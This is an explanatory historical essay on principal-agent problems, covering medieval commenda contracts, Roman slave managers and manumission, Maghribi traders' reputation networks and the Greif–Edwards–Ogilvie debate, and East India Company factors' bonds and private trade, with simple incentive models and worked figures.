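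Small investors could use these contracts too. In Macmillan's *Contract for a Trading Venture*, two Genoese agents, Embrone and Master Alberto, set out for Corsica and Sardinia in 1198 with £142. Only £8 was their own. The rest came from more than a dozen people, including a tanner and a hemp-seller who put in £5 each. (The listed sums total £132. The missing £10 probably came from Guglielmo, who gives instructions later in the contract but has no sum beside his name.) The agents kept all the profit on their own money and a quarter of the profit on everyone else's. A 20 per cent profit would have earned them £1.60 on their £8 and £6.70 on the other £134, for a total of £8.30, more than they had put in.

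The qirad of Islamic law resembled the one-sided commenda. The investor and the agent could agree on any fraction of the profit, such as a half or a third, but not on a fixed sum, which might have used up the whole profit. The agent had to restore the capital before he took his share. If he lost money through no fault of his own, the investor bore the loss and the agent got nothing for his work.

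### When the agent had to pay for a loss

These rules protected an agent who kept his agreement. Giovanni had promised to sail to Thebes with a particular captain, Gosmiro da Molino, and to put whatever he earned with the goods back into the venture. If he broke any term, he had to repay Sevasto double the capital and profit, out of his land, his house or anything else he owned. He would have owed Sevasto nothing after a shipwreck on the way to Thebes, but at least £400 if he had taken the money somewhere else and lost it there. Gosmiro witnessed the contract, so one person on the voyage knew what Giovanni had promised.

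Some Genoese contracts gave the agent more discretion. In September 1163, Ansaldo Garraton carried £88 for an investor called Stabile and £44 of his own. The contract let him go to Tunis or wherever his ship went, and send the money home on whatever ship he thought best. They probably wrote down the second permission because Ansaldo would otherwise have been liable for the money if the other ship sank. In the venture of 1198, nine people allowed the agents to send part of the proceeds to two of the investors in Genoa, who could reinvest it and ship it out again. One of the two, Giordano Clerico, had put in £25, more than anyone else.

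An investor in a qirad could likewise restrict the agent to certain places or goods, and an agent who ignored the restriction became liable for the capital. Jurists cited a tradition that al-Abbas, the Prophet's uncle, forbade his agents to carry his money by sea, camp with it in a valley or buy live animals with it. If they did any of these things and lost the money, they had to repay it. This story is as hard to verify as the one about his twenty slaves, but it suggests which risks jurists expected an investor to rule out.

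### Gains without losses

An agent who shares in profits but not in losses has a reason to gamble. Suppose he can choose between two voyages. The safe one always earns 20 per cent. The risky one has an even chance of earning 80 per cent or losing 60 per cent, so it earns 10 per cent on average. The table gives each party's average result, with £100 of capital in the one-sided form and £200 plus £100 in the two-sided form.

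| Contract and voyage | Investor's average gain | Agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, safe | £15 | £5 |
| One-sided, risky | £0 | £10 |
| Two-sided, safe | £30 | £30 |
| Two-sided, risky | £0 | £30 |

In the one-sided form, the agent doubles his average pay by choosing the voyage that is worse for the investor. In the two-sided form, he gains nothing on average by gambling and might lose £60 of his own money, so a cautious man would choose the safe voyage. The investor still can't be sure the agent will choose it, because he might enjoy a gamble or need a large profit to pay his debts.

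Naming the port and the ship also limited what the agent could gamble on, but he could still sell on credit to a doubtful buyer once he arrived. An investor could refuse to use him again, and this threat was stronger if the investor paid him more than anyone else would. A fixed salary would have removed the temptation to gamble, but also much of the reason to look for a good price. The English chartered companies later paid salaries and often had to let their factors trade for themselves as well.

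A share of the profit also gave the agent a reason to report less profit than he had made. Giovanni Barozzi came back from Thebes in 1072 with the proceeds of £50 from Domenico Zopulo and £25 of his own. He gave an account of the capital and profit and handed over Domenico's share under oath. Domenico then returned the original contract, declared any copy void and promised to pay £5 in gold if he ever reopened the matter. This release ended Barozzi's exposure to the double penalty, which gave him a good reason to come home and settle. But the release records no check of his prices, and Domenico may have had little more than the oath to rely on.

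### Saving for freedom

A Roman slave with a peculium also had something to lose. The jurist Julian discussed a slave whose master had allowed him to spend eight gold pieces on a sub-slave, but who paid more. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci explain that the extra cost fell on the slave's peculium, not on the master's other property. If the slave paid ten, he had two fewer gold pieces toward whatever he was saving for.

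Many slaves were saving to buy their freedom. The master already owned the fund, but the slave might never have earned the money without expecting to benefit from it. Koops (2020), in *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome*, finds that slaves often paid for their freedom from the fund and could apparently save the price in years rather than decades, although the evidence is scarce. If the master of the oil shop asked for 2,000 sesterces, a slave who saved 500 a year would need four years, and one who saved 1,000 would need two. The master got a hard-working shopkeeper in the meantime, and at the end he had enough money to buy a replacement.

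The same incentive could encourage theft, because 500 sesterces stolen from the master's takings brought a slave as close to freedom as 500 earned. Columella, who wrote on farming in the first century AD, advised owners not to let farm overseers trade for their own profit, because such trading made the accounts harder to settle.

Some owners dealt with this by making freedom depend on the accounts. Antonius Silvanus, a cavalryman stationed at Alexandria, wrote in his will of 142 that his slave Cronion would be free if he had handled everything properly and transferred it to the heir. The historian Thomas Wiedemann saw this as a reward for faithful service from a master who wanted to appear kind. Koops reads it more like the end of a partnership. Cronion probably knew what Silvanus owned better than the heir did, and the promise gave him a reason to tell the truth. The Digest contains about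 seventy examples of wills that freed a slave on condition that he render his accounts.

The jurists had to decide how exact those accounts must be. An owner promised his accountant Calenus freedom, his fund and a legacy of 100 if he had kept the books diligently. Calenus handled both his own money and his master's, so the less he paid over to the heir, the more he kept. Pomponius therefore required care that benefited the master, not the slave. But it was not always possible to separate the two sets of money, and some jurists allowed a slave to give security for the part that remained unclear, because otherwise hardly anyone would have been freed. A slave could also make up missing money from his own fund. Celsus held that if the heir stopped him from selling things in the fund to raise the money, the slave became free anyway.

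Koops admits that a slave might still lie in the hope of getting both his freedom and the money. Someone like Calenus could lose his freedom and his legacy if the heir discovered the lie, but an heir who knew little about the estate might not notice it.

The master could break his side of the bargain more easily. Silvanus could have taken back Cronion's fund or changed his will at any time before he died. But the law recognised agreements about freedom, and some conditions stayed with a slave even if he was sold. Custom also helped. Pliny the Younger wrote that he let his slaves make a sort of will and treated it as binding, as long as they left their things to someone in the household, though honouring it was still his choice.

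### How often owners freed slaves, and what they still expected

A promise of freedom is a good incentive only if owners usually keep it. The historian Géza Alföldy studied more than 1,800 epitaphs and found that most of the former slaves they commemorated had gained their freedom before 30, or by 40 at the latest. Critics replied that epitaphs overrepresent successful former slaves and people who died young. Census returns from Roman Egypt suggest that owners generally freed men in their thirties, but the returns cover three centuries and mention only 118 slaves. Owners in Egypt did not usually free women who could still bear children, and some Romans offered women freedom as a reward for bearing children, who became the owner's slaves.

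In a model by the historian Walter Scheidel, owners free 10 to 20 per cent of their slaves aged 25 and over every five years, so roughly half to three-quarters are free by 50. Koops notes that other scholars have mostly accepted this estimate without comment because they have no better one. But Scheidel assumed the rates, so we can't infer from his model what a particular slave had reason to expect.

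A master who freed a slave became his patron, and could expect respect, support if the patron fell into need and, if the slave had promised it, a certain number of days' work. A slave freed by will owed the heir much less. Koops says Cronion would not have had to work for Silvanus's son, support him or show him any special deference. A slave who paid for his freedom also reduced what his patron could claim later, so the owner had some choice between a higher price now and more services afterwards.

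### Rewards for some, pain for others

Not every slave had such prospects. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea 1984) explained the difference by the kind of work. Some jobs mainly need effort, which an overseer can see and pain can increase. Others mainly need care, and a frightened or resentful worker may do them badly without anyone noticing in time. An overseer can measure how many feet of ditch a slave has dug, but he cannot easily tell whether a slave banker has checked a borrower's story. On this argument, owners would beat the ditch-digger and reward the banker. Fenoaltea applied the same model to free workers, for instance to explain why some employers pay bonuses and others impose penalties.

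*Slavery versus Labor* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira, 2021) examines when a principal would buy a slave rather than hire a free worker. It identifies two advantages for the owner. The slave could not leave, which saved the cost of replacing him, and the owner could punish him physically, which made orders cheaper to enforce. Both advantages also applied to skilled slaves. An owner who had paid to train an accountant would have lost a good deal if the man could have left to work for someone else, so even a master who rewarded his accountant benefited from the power to keep him.

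Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, puts more weight on rewards. He argues that frequent manumission encouraged slaves to cooperate, and that Roman slaves were part of a general labour market in a way that slaves in the Americas were not. This may describe some skilled urban slaves fairly well. But a slave whose master set a high price for his freedom could only accept it or remain a slave, whereas a free worker could turn down bad terms.

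Some of the evidence fits a division between care and effort. Diodorus, a Greek historian of the first century BC, wrote that slaves in the Spanish mines preferred death to life. Farms fit the division less well, as Varro's advice about slaves' animals suggests. A late fourth-century inscription from the island of Thera lists 152 slaves on one farming estate and gives the ages of 87. The small number of older men suggests that the owner freed many men after the age of 30, although he may also have left some off the list to avoid tax. Koops warns that almost nothing is known about most agricultural slaves, including whether their owners ever freed them.

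Scheidel (2005) argues that large-scale slavery depended on a combination of conditions, including the available incentives and the society's values as well as the type of work. Two owners with similar farms might therefore have treated their slaves quite differently.

### What stood behind the rewards

Masters could beat their slaves, chain them or make them grind grain. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci suggest this is one reason Roman jurists wrote so little about disputes between a master and his slave manager. A master who could punish his manager did not need to sue him. The lack of legal writing about these disputes is therefore poor evidence that masters and their managers got on well.

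A master could also sell a slave away from his family and friends. Under Roman law, the sale did not include the slave's fund unless the parties agreed to include it. A slave who ran a shop and had almost saved enough to buy his freedom could lose his savings and have to start again under a new master.

Roman courts tortured slaves to obtain evidence. They generally did not use a slave's evidence against his own master, except in cases such as treason. The emperor Antoninus Pius allowed torture even in disputes about money if there was no other way to find the truth. A slave who kept accounts could thus be tortured because only he knew what was in them. Ulpian warned that the results were unreliable, since some people could endure anything and others would tell any lie to make the pain stop.

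### Callistus the banker

The fullest account of a slave manager who failed comes from his enemy Hippolytus. In *The Refutation of All Heresies*, Hippolytus says that Callistus, a Christian slave in Rome under the emperor Commodus, ran a bank for his master, Carpophorus. (This is not the Callistus who received the emperor's answer in 222.) Carpophorus gave him a large sum and told him to make a profit with it. Widows and other Christians deposited money at the bank because they thought they were entrusting it to Carpophorus.

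According to Hippolytus, Callistus made away with all of it. When Carpophorus heard this and demanded an account, Callistus fled to the harbour and boarded the first ship ready to sail. Carpophorus followed him. Callistus saw him coming and threw himself into the sea, but the sailors pulled him out, and Carpophorus put him to work in the mill where masters punished their slaves.

Some fellow Christians then asked Carpophorus to release Callistus, who said that certain people were holding money of his. Carpophorus replied that he was worried about the deposits rather than his own money, and he let Callistus go. Callistus went to a synagogue on the Sabbath and caused a disturbance. The congregation beat him and took him before Fuscianus, the city prefect. Carpophorus hurried to the court and told Fuscianus that Callistus was not a Christian and wanted to die after losing his master's money.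 Fuscianus had Callistus flogged and sent him to a mine in Sardinia. Callistus was freed some years later with a group of Christian prisoners and eventually became bishop of Rome.

Hippolytus bitterly opposed Callistus in the Roman church and called him an "impostor and knave". Historians have long disagreed about how much of his story to believe. In the nineteenth century, Henry Milman accepted nearly all of it, while Dollinger defended Callistus in *Hippolytus and Callistus*. Hippolytus probably could not have invented the bank or the mine, since many people in Rome would have remembered them, but he is much less reliable on what Callistus intended. He says Callistus went to the synagogue to get himself killed and only pretended to be seeing people about money. If people there did owe Callistus money, though, he may have gone to collect it. The bank could also have failed because of bad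 loans, which the depositors would have found hard to tell apart from theft.

Hippolytus attributes Carpophorus's concern for the depositors to piety, but Carpophorus may also have had a financial motive. If he had appointed Callistus to run the bank, he owed them the full amount. Hippolytus mentions no fund for Callistus and no promise of freedom, though he may have left them out. Callistus did have reason to fear his master, which gave him a motive to hide the losses and then to run, when an earlier confession might have saved some of the money. Sending him to the mill made things worse for the depositors, because he could not collect debts while he was grinding grain. Hippolytus does not say whether the widows got their money back.

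## Reputation among merchants and their agents abroad

Carpophorus could chase his slave Callistus to the harbour and punish him by sending him to the mill, but a Jewish merchant in Old Cairo had no such power over the friend who sold his flax in Palermo. The voyage took 13 to 50 days, the friend was a free man, and the merchant usually couldn't sue him for doing the job badly. Yet the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants whose families mostly came from the Maghrib (the Muslim lands west of Egypt), regularly trusted one another with their goods. Historians agree that these traders worried about their reputations, but disagree about how far this kept agents honest and how much the courts helped.

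### Friends who traded for each other

Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, describes the traders' usual arrangement, the *suhba* or formal friendship. Each man did business for the other without pay, and every service created a duty to return one of equal value, though not necessarily of the same kind. A minor trader might spend two weeks gathering flax for a prominent one, who could write him a short letter of introduction in return. Neither could sue the other for idleness or poor work. The traders also formed profit-sharing partnerships and occasionally hired agents for a wage.

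The Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo, held letters in which agents reported prices, the names of people who had witnessed their sales, and which ships had left or were still loading. Traders often gave loose instructions because markets changed before a letter could arrive. One trader asked Ibn Awkal, the richest merchant of his circle in Old Cairo, to buy pearls, but let him use his own judgment if pearls were scarce that year. A trader who gave such an instruction could not easily tell afterwards whether pearls had really been scarce.

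Large merchants checked their agents' reports by writing to several people in each port. An agent who reported a low price for flax knew that somebody else might report a higher one. This check worked less well in places without a regular post, where merchants complained about the agent or reported a loss in more than half of the transactions they described. Part of the difference may be because trade away from the main routes was probably riskier anyway.

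In about 70 per cent of the letters, the writer judges how another merchant had behaved or might behave. Agents complained as well. Musa ben Hisda told Ibn Awkal that his letter had left him with "a heart laden with anxiety", and protested that Ibn Awkal had believed other men's accusations against him.

### Greif's coalition

The economist Avner Greif argued that the traders belonged to a coalition, an informal group with shared rules about whom to employ. In the simple model in his 1993 paper, *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, members hired only other members as agents, and no member would hire an agent who had cheated another member. If a known cheat sent out goods of his own, his agents could cheat him and other members would still hire them.

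The last rule mattered because most traders were both agents and principals. By Greif's count, 71 per cent of the traders who appear repeatedly in his sources acted as both, compared with 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. An agent who stole his friend's flax in Palermo therefore risked losing any goods he had sent to his own agent in Old Cairo.

The model gives the lowest pay at which an agent does better by staying honest. *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord, 2006) restates Greif's equations, which become simpler if we assume that an agent earns nothing while out of work. The values below are invented.

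| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | The agent's pay per season | To be found |
| *A* | What he gains from one theft | 100 dinars |
| *d* | What a dinar next season is worth to him now | 0.9 |
| *s* | The chance each season that the relationship ends anyway, for instance because the merchant goes bankrupt | 0.2 |
| *h* | The chance each season that an honest agent out of work finds a new merchant | 0.5 |
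| *c* | The same chance for a known cheat | Varies |

Let *V* be the value to an agent of having a job and staying honest. An agent who is looking for work may have to wait, so his prospects are worth only a fraction of *V*. If his chance of finding a job each season is *x*, the fraction is

*R*(*x*) = *x* / (1 − *d*(1 − *x*))

An honest agent collects his pay this season. Next season he either still has his job or has lost it through no fault of his own and is looking for another:

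*V* = *W* + *d*(1 − *s*)*V* + *d* *s* *R*(*h*)*V*

An agent who steals gets *A* now, but then has to look for work as a known cheat. If we assume that any merchant who does take him on treats him like everyone else from then on, stealing is worth

*A* + *d* *R*(*c*)*V*

Honesty pays if *V* is at least this large. Solving for the agent's pay gives

*W* ≥ *A* × [1 − *d*(1 − *s*) − *d* *s* *R*(*h*)] / [1 − *d* *R*(*c*)]

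With the example values, *R*(*h*) is about 0.91 and the numerator is about 0.116. The result then depends on how other merchants treat an agent who has cheated.

| Response of other merchants | Cheat's chance of a job (*c*) | Lowest pay that keeps an agent honest |
|---|---|---|
| They don't hear of the theft, or they ignore it | 0.5 | 64 dinars |
| Most of them refuse to hire him | 0.1 | 22 dinars |
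| All of them refuse to hire him | 0 | 12 dinars |

A merchant whose only punishment for theft was dismissal would have to pay an agent 64 dinars a season to keep him from stealing goods worth 100 dinars. If every other merchant also refused to hire an agent who had stolen, 12 dinars a season would be enough.

In Greif's model, even a merchant whom the thief never harmed has a reason not to hire him, because working relationships sometimes end by chance. An honest agent who loses his job through bad luck can expect to find another, but a known cheat can't, so the cheat has less to lose by stealing again. Setting both *h* and *c* to zero shows that a merchant would have to pay the cheat 28 dinars to keep him honest. The merchant would rather hire an honest man for 12, whatever he thinks of the original theft. If relationships never ended by chance, either man would stay honest for 10 dinars,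 and the merchant would have no reason to prefer the honest one.

Harbord points out that this argument explains why merchants would not hire a known cheat, but not why the victim would dismiss him. If it costs anything to find a new agent and nobody else saw the theft, the victim does better to say nothing and keep his agent. Agents who expect this will steal. In Harbord's solution, the thief pays his victim at least as much as he gained and keeps his job. He agrees to pay because permanent exclusion would cost him more. The traders also avoid losing a useful agent over a mistake. However, a merchant who can collect compensation has a reason to invent thefts. Harbord suggests that the rule allowing agents to cheat anyone who had cheated may have discouraged this, if the traders also applied it to merchants who lied.

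Bernstein objects, more basically, that formal friends did not pay each other wages. Greif suggested to her that a merchant could reward a good agent with better services, but Bernstein replies that this would only have increased what the agent owed the merchant. Harbord's second model avoids the problem by treating each trader as both merchant and agent, who stays honest to avoid losing the services he receives. The 12 and 64 dinars are therefore better understood as the value of a formal friend's services for a season than as a salary.

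### Three disputed letters

The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected the whole account. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), they examined the five letters that Greif had used as direct evidence and concluded that none showed a coalition at work. Greif responded to their reading of each letter in *The Maghribi traders* (2012).

In 1055 Abun ben Sadaqa wrote from Jerusalem to Hayyim ben Ammar in Alexandria. People were saying that Abun had consumed a Maghribi elder's money, and as the story spread the sum had grown from a hundred gold coins to a thousand. Hayyim was ashamed to receive Abun's letters, and Nahray ben Nissim, a leading merchant in Old Cairo, had stopped answering them. Greif described this in his early articles as a boycott by merchants as far away as Sicily, and said it ended when Abun compensated the man he had wronged.

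Edwards and Ogilvie read much less into the letter. They argued that the elder might not have been a merchant and that the quarrel could have been about an inheritance. Abun also mentioned what someone had heard in a "court", which suggested to them that his accusers had used the law. The rumour had reached only places within about 315 miles of Jerusalem, and Hayyim had a Sicilian name but was living in Egypt. None of Abun's surviving letters mentions compensation, and within four years he was doing business with Nahray again.

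Greif replied that the word translated as "court" was *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where people met. Moshe Gil, the historian who edited the letters, had identified the money as the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily who died in Jerusalem. Greif also found it hard to believe that Hayyim would not have told his relatives in Sicily. In another letter, Abun complained that nobody in the region would go into business with him.

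Greif seems to be right about the hall and, most importantly, right that people Abun had not harmed were avoiding him. But the boycott in Sicily is an inference from Hayyim's family ties, and Greif's reply offers no evidence that Abun paid compensation. The letter shows that a trader could lose business in several towns over a scandal, but not that every trader took part.

Courts are more prominent in a dispute from around 1040. Yaqub ibn Allan, a merchant in Old Cairo, accused Yahya ben Musa, his agent in Tunisia, of failing to send him the proceeds of a sale. Yahya wrote that after a power of attorney arrived from Egypt, people turned against him and his dead father's debtors withheld what they owed. Edwards and Ogilvie emphasise that the hostility began with a legal document and that a judge ended it. They take the case as evidence that merchants expected courts to work across 1,300 miles.

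Greif notes that Yaqub had already appealed to the court several times without result. Yaqub now threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about Yahya's conduct. The debtors withheld their money without a judge's order, and Yahya mainly wanted the judge to clear his name. The two readings are easier to reconcile than either side allows. A power of attorney gave people in Tunisia a better reason than gossip to believe the accusation, and they could put pressure on Yahya when the court in Old Cairo could not.

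In the last case, Khalluf ben Musa, in Palermo, sold pepper for Yeshua ben Ismail of Alexandria at a low price and later got more for his own. He shared the gain with Yeshua, although Greif says he had no legal duty to do so, and in the same letter he asked to settle their accounts. Greif argues that since Khalluf was ending the relationship, he must have been protecting his reputation with other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to make it easier to part from a difficult partner, and they point out that the two later went to court. Greif answers that the lawsuit came twelve years later and was about something else.

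We can't tell from the letter which motive Khalluf had. But he also wrote in it that if he had listened to what people said, he would never have become Yeshua's partner. So he had heard something bad about Yeshua and went into business with him anyway. We don't know what the complaint was, but if it was about cheating, at least one trader did not follow the rule.

### Counting lawsuits and outsiders

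Edwards and Ogilvie also argued that the traders had little need for a coalition because they had courts. Jewish courts registered partnerships, certified accounts and appointed people to collect debts abroad. Traders sometimes also went to Muslim judges, and Gil describes the authorities sending soldiers to make a debtor pay.

Greif accepts that the traders used courts but disputes that they relied on them to discipline agents abroad. He found at most four lawsuits between Maghribi principals and agents among the many references his critics gave. He also counted 29 court documents among the 745 in Gil's main collection. Twelve of these concerned trade, but six of the twelve were contracts, so at most six documents, or 0.8 per cent of the collection, might come from disputes over agents.

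Edwards and Ogilvie later objected that the Geniza gives a distorted picture. People put papers there because they might contain the name of God in Hebrew letters, so records from Muslim courts, which were in Arabic script, would mostly be missing. This is a fair objection to the 0.8 per cent figure, but another of Greif's comparisons, of 105 partnership documents from the same archive, partly answers it. About 35 of the documents concern long-distance trade, and at most three of those show a dispute. The other 70 concern local commerce and industry, and 22 of those show one. The archive therefore preserved business quarrels that reached a court, but few of them were about long-distance trade.

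Few lawsuits could still mean that agents behaved well because they feared the court. Greif concedes that the number of cases cannot settle this, but he points out that the Jewish courts were weak. They awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments, so an agent who delayed payment had little reason to fear a lawsuit. In 1085 the merchant Yahuda ibn Sighmar took steps to sue a former partner who had sent him neither money nor accounts since about 1075, and he did so only after hearing that the man was in Old Cairo.

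If only the coalition kept agents honest, members should have avoided outsiders. Edwards and Ogilvie found several members who dealt with them, including a merchant in Sicily who held oil in partnership with both Jews and Muslims. Greif traced their examples and found between six and ten Muslim agents and partners, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones, or less than 2 per cent of the total. He thinks a few exceptions are to be expected. An outsider had no future business with other members to lose, so a merchant would use one only if the profit justified the risk.

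The true share of outsiders was probably higher, because Maghribi traders usually wrote to one another in Hebrew script and to Muslims in Arabic script, and few of the letters to Muslims would have ended up in a synagogue. Ibn Awkal employed at least one scribe who could write to his Muslim agents. Even so, outsiders would have been common only if a great many such letters were lost.

By 2012 the positions had moved closer together. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accepted that some traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements informally. They still denied that this web had a fixed membership or excluded outsiders, and they thought European merchants did much the same. Greif disagrees about Europe, citing a study of thousands of letters from a sixteenth-century Genoese family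 in which nobody told an outsider the details of a deal. The contrast with the Geniza letters is striking, though five centuries separate the two sets.

### Gossip with legal help

The historian Jessica Goldberg takes a position between the two. *Making Reputation Work* (Goldberg 2011) accepts much of the criticism of Greif but argues that the business community, as a group, did help to enforce agreements, though not in the way he proposed. Goldberg (2012) describes merchants who used both personal gossip and legal mechanisms, and finds no evidence that they ever excluded an established merchant or could have done so. Bernstein quotes her conclusion that reputation was only "a very minor plank" on top of market and legal institutions.

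The merchants' representative, an official found in most trading towns, shows how hard it is to separate reputation from legal enforcement. He was usually a successful merchant with foreign connections. He kept a warehouse where traders met, received their letters, organised auctions and brought in notaries to register contracts. He also settled disputes, and a merchant abroad could give him a power of attorney to collect a debt. He therefore knew who had stopped writing to whom, and he could act in court for the wronged party. When a local trader went bankrupt, Muslim officials sometimes made his fellow merchants cover what he owed to foreigners, which gave them a reason to pay attention to his dealings too.

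Bernstein thinks reputation could have done more to keep agents honest than Goldberg allows, even without a coalition. Traders in each port knew one another from the market and the synagogue, and a few great merchants linked the ports. Ibn Awkal had close connections in Tunisia and Sicily, and so did Nahray a generation later. News of a theft in Palermo could reach Old Cairo through only a few people. Bernstein's evidence, about 200 letters in English translation, shows that such routes existed, but it is less clear how often a merchant lost business because of news that travelled along them.

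The routes also favoured the people at the centre. When Ibn Awkal, unhappy with his share of the profit, held back money he owed to Samhun ben Daud in Tunisia, Samhun could not pay his own creditors. They sent letters condemning Samhun, who complained that his honour was ruined. Ibn Awkal's nephew in Palermo lost money on his uncle's flax and covered the loss with profits from his own pepper and silk, although he didn't have to. Small traders could not put similar pressure on Ibn Awkal, who was slow to answer letters and sometimes neglected their business. They mostly complained politely and went on working for him. Many of these agents had as much reason to worry about their principal as he had to worry about them, a risk that Greif's model leaves out because only agents cheat in it.

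### What a reputation depends on

Reputation could work only if people knew who the cheat was. A trader's name usually identified his father and often his home town. When Abun was in trouble, he signed himself "al-Qabisi", after his birthplace in North Africa, apparently to remind Hayyim that he was a fellow Maghribi. If a cheat could have returned under another name, he would have been as likely to be hired as an honest man, and merchants in the example would have had to pay 64 dinars again. AI agents that can change identity raise the same problem. Employers whose agents came from many unrelated families, such as the English chartered companies, could not count on relatives and neighbours to spread news of cheating.

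News of cheating also had to reach merchants in time, and Edwards and Ogilvie doubt that it could. They mention two brothers in Algeria who wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. But their standard, that every trader must hear quickly of every theft, is too strict. As Greif says, it is enough that a merchant can find out about an agent before hiring him. In the example, if a cheat still had a one-in-ten chance of finding work each season, the necessary pay rose from 12 dinars to 22, still far below 64. False news was a more serious problem. Abun's supposed debt grew tenfold as people repeated it, and a trader who could lose his business over a rumour had less to gain from being honest.

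Finally, the agent had to want the future business. Abraham ben Saadya sent his brother and his son to Old Cairo with goods to sell. The brother became the pupil of an alchemist, who ran away leaving a large debt. The authorities suspected the brother of helping the alchemist escape, so they seized the goods and arrested Abraham's son and another relative, who both died after torture. The brother bribed officials to release the goods, and Abraham had to ask the Jewish court to help him get them back. Greif's explanation is that the brother saw his future in alchemy, not trade. The next season's business is worth nothing to such a man. If *d* is zero in the formula, the lowest pay that keeps him honest is 100 dinars, as much as he could steal.

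## Contracts, sureties and permitted private trade in the chartered companies

The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, used written contracts to keep its factors (merchant agents) honest because it could not rely on gossip to do so. A factor promised to serve faithfully, and other people, called sureties, promised to pay if he didn't. The directors in London changed the terms during the seventeenth century, as the money a factor could make by breaking his promises grew to far more than breaking them could cost him.

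The factor also had time to hide what he had done. A letter to India usually took six months or more, and ships sailed only in certain seasons, so the directors could wait well over a year for an answer. A factor at Surat, the company's main port in western India, could borrow from the company's cash, buy cotton, sell it at another port and put the money back before anyone in London knew it was gone. If the cotton was lost at sea, the company might never get its money back.

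### How factors served themselves

Besides borrowing from the cash, a factor could engage in self-dealing by secretly selling to his own employer. Suppose he bought 1,000 pieces of cloth for £400 and had a local merchant pose as the owner and sell them to the company for £500. The books would show an ordinary purchase, and the directors would suspect nothing unless they knew the price of cloth in that town that month. He could also send his own goods to London on the company's ships, taking up cargo space and competing with the company's sales. Or he could accept payments from local merchants for giving them the company's business.

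Private trade also used up working time. British History Online's *East Indies*, a series of summaries of company and government papers, records that in October 1633 two surgeon's mates from the *James* complained about the ship's surgeon, Nicholas Brethers. They said he had spent days on shore pursuing private trade while men lay sick on board, and that he had kept the key to his medicine chest and had not told them how to treat anyone.

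The company sent dogs to the Indies as presents. In January 1631 the directors noted that ships' commanders had been refusing to carry these dogs while taking their own to sell. They ordered that in future nobody should take any dog that the company had not put on board.

### How the directors found out

A single factor's accounts could hide a lot, so the directors compared records made by different people. If the factory's books listed 500 bales and the ship's papers listed 520, somebody had to explain the other 20. Manorial clerks could check cash against grain in the same way. Both methods had the same weakness, because a false price could be recorded consistently. The cloth sold at an inflated price would appear in every record as 1,000 pieces at £500.

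The directors therefore also depended on factors to report their colleagues' private trade. Factors had a duty to do this, but they also had reasons to keep quiet. They lived together in a small house far from home, and a man who traded for himself could hardly accuse the others. In one letter that British History Online summarises, a group of factors told the company that they could not say who was trading privately or for how much. They may not have known, though they seemed sure that a good deal of private trade was going on.

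Other men confessed to private trade. In June 1631 a Mr Page gave the directors a paper stating what he called the "very true and total sum" of his private commerce and asked for mercy. The directors then let him have his carpets, clothes and linen, and anything else that wasn't merchandise, if he paid the freight. They had leverage because Page's belongings had come home on their ships and they could decide when to release them. His paper is therefore weak evidence of how much he had traded, since he wanted his goods back and had good reason to admit whatever the directors already knew, but little reason to admit more.

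The company sometimes sent investigators. In the 1670s Streynsham Master inspected the factories on India's east coast and in Bengal, and reformed their bookkeeping. In 1682 William Hedges went out to Bengal with orders to arrest Matthias Vincent, who had been running the company's trade there. Investigators could question people and open warehouses, which the directors could not do by letter. But they arrived long after the events, needed the help of the people they were investigating, and had interests of their own. Hedges quarrelled with the other factors, and the directors dismissed him in 1684.

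### From a £200 bond to double damages

The legal scholar Gabriel Rauterberg has traced the company's contracts through its archives. In 1608 a factor had to find two sureties, people who would answer for him, and give a bond for £200. The signers acknowledged a fixed debt, payable only if the factor broke his promises. The company could then sue for the £200 in England, where the sureties lived, without having to pursue the factor around the Indian Ocean.

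The sureties had a reason to recommend only a factor they trusted, but once he had sailed, they knew even less about his conduct than the directors did. And a factor who made £2,000 from a forbidden cargo could repay his sureties the whole £200 and keep £1,800.

English law weakened the bond further. The company could recover no more than £200 on it, even if its loss was larger. If the loss was smaller, the signers could ask the Court of Chancery, which could relax the strict rules of the common law, to reduce the debt to the actual loss. By the early eighteenth century the common-law courts could do much the same.

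In 1657 the company began letting its factors trade on their own account within India, but not between India and Europe. A factor who broke the ban owed the company double what he had gained. The company gave up the trade that was hardest to watch from London and kept the one that mattered most to shareholders. The narrower ban was also easier to enforce, because goods bound for Europe had to go on a few large ships, while a factor could send cotton along the Indian coast in anybody's boat.

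In the same year, 1657, the company's capital became permanent. Jennings, in *The East India Company's Transition*, explains that investors had previously put money into stocks that the company wound up after a set number of years. A company that expected to trade indefinitely could offer its factors long careers, which made the threat of dismissal more serious, though the shared date doesn't prove that the directors connected the two changes.

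Unlike a fixed bond, damages of double the gain rose with the size of the fraud. But the company had to find out what the gain was, and usually only the factor knew. Chancery was useful here too, because it could make a defendant answer questions on oath and produce his accounts. In *East-India Company v. Blake*, which Chancery decided in 1673, the company sought £26,000, or 130 times the bond of 1608. The defendant was probably the William Blake who had run the company's trade in Bengal in the 1660s. *A Calendar of The Court Minutes etc., of The East India Company* shows the directors hiring a factor for the same region in the early 1670s at £25 a year, so the claim equalled 1,040 years of that factor's salary. The claim may have been too high, but even a tenth of it would have been 13 times the old bond.

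The same minutes show that the company routinely controlled private trade. The directors let one man export a chest of looking-glasses without paying freight. They charged another the fine on coral he had bought from a man who had taken it out on the company's ship *Bombay*. They cancelled the bond and covenants of Simon Breton, purser of the *Charles*, probably because he had settled his accounts. A servant who wanted his sureties released had to satisfy the directors first.

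### Why dismissal could work better than a bond

Hejeebu concludes that the combination of private trade and dismissal made these contracts work, while salaries and bonds did little. A factor who traded for himself used the company's ships, buildings and standing with local rulers. If the directors dismissed him, he lost both his small salary and the chance to make a fortune through private trade.

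The effect is easier to see with numbers. If a factor gains *G* from a fraud and the company catches and punishes him with probability *p*, his average result is

*G* − *p* × penalty

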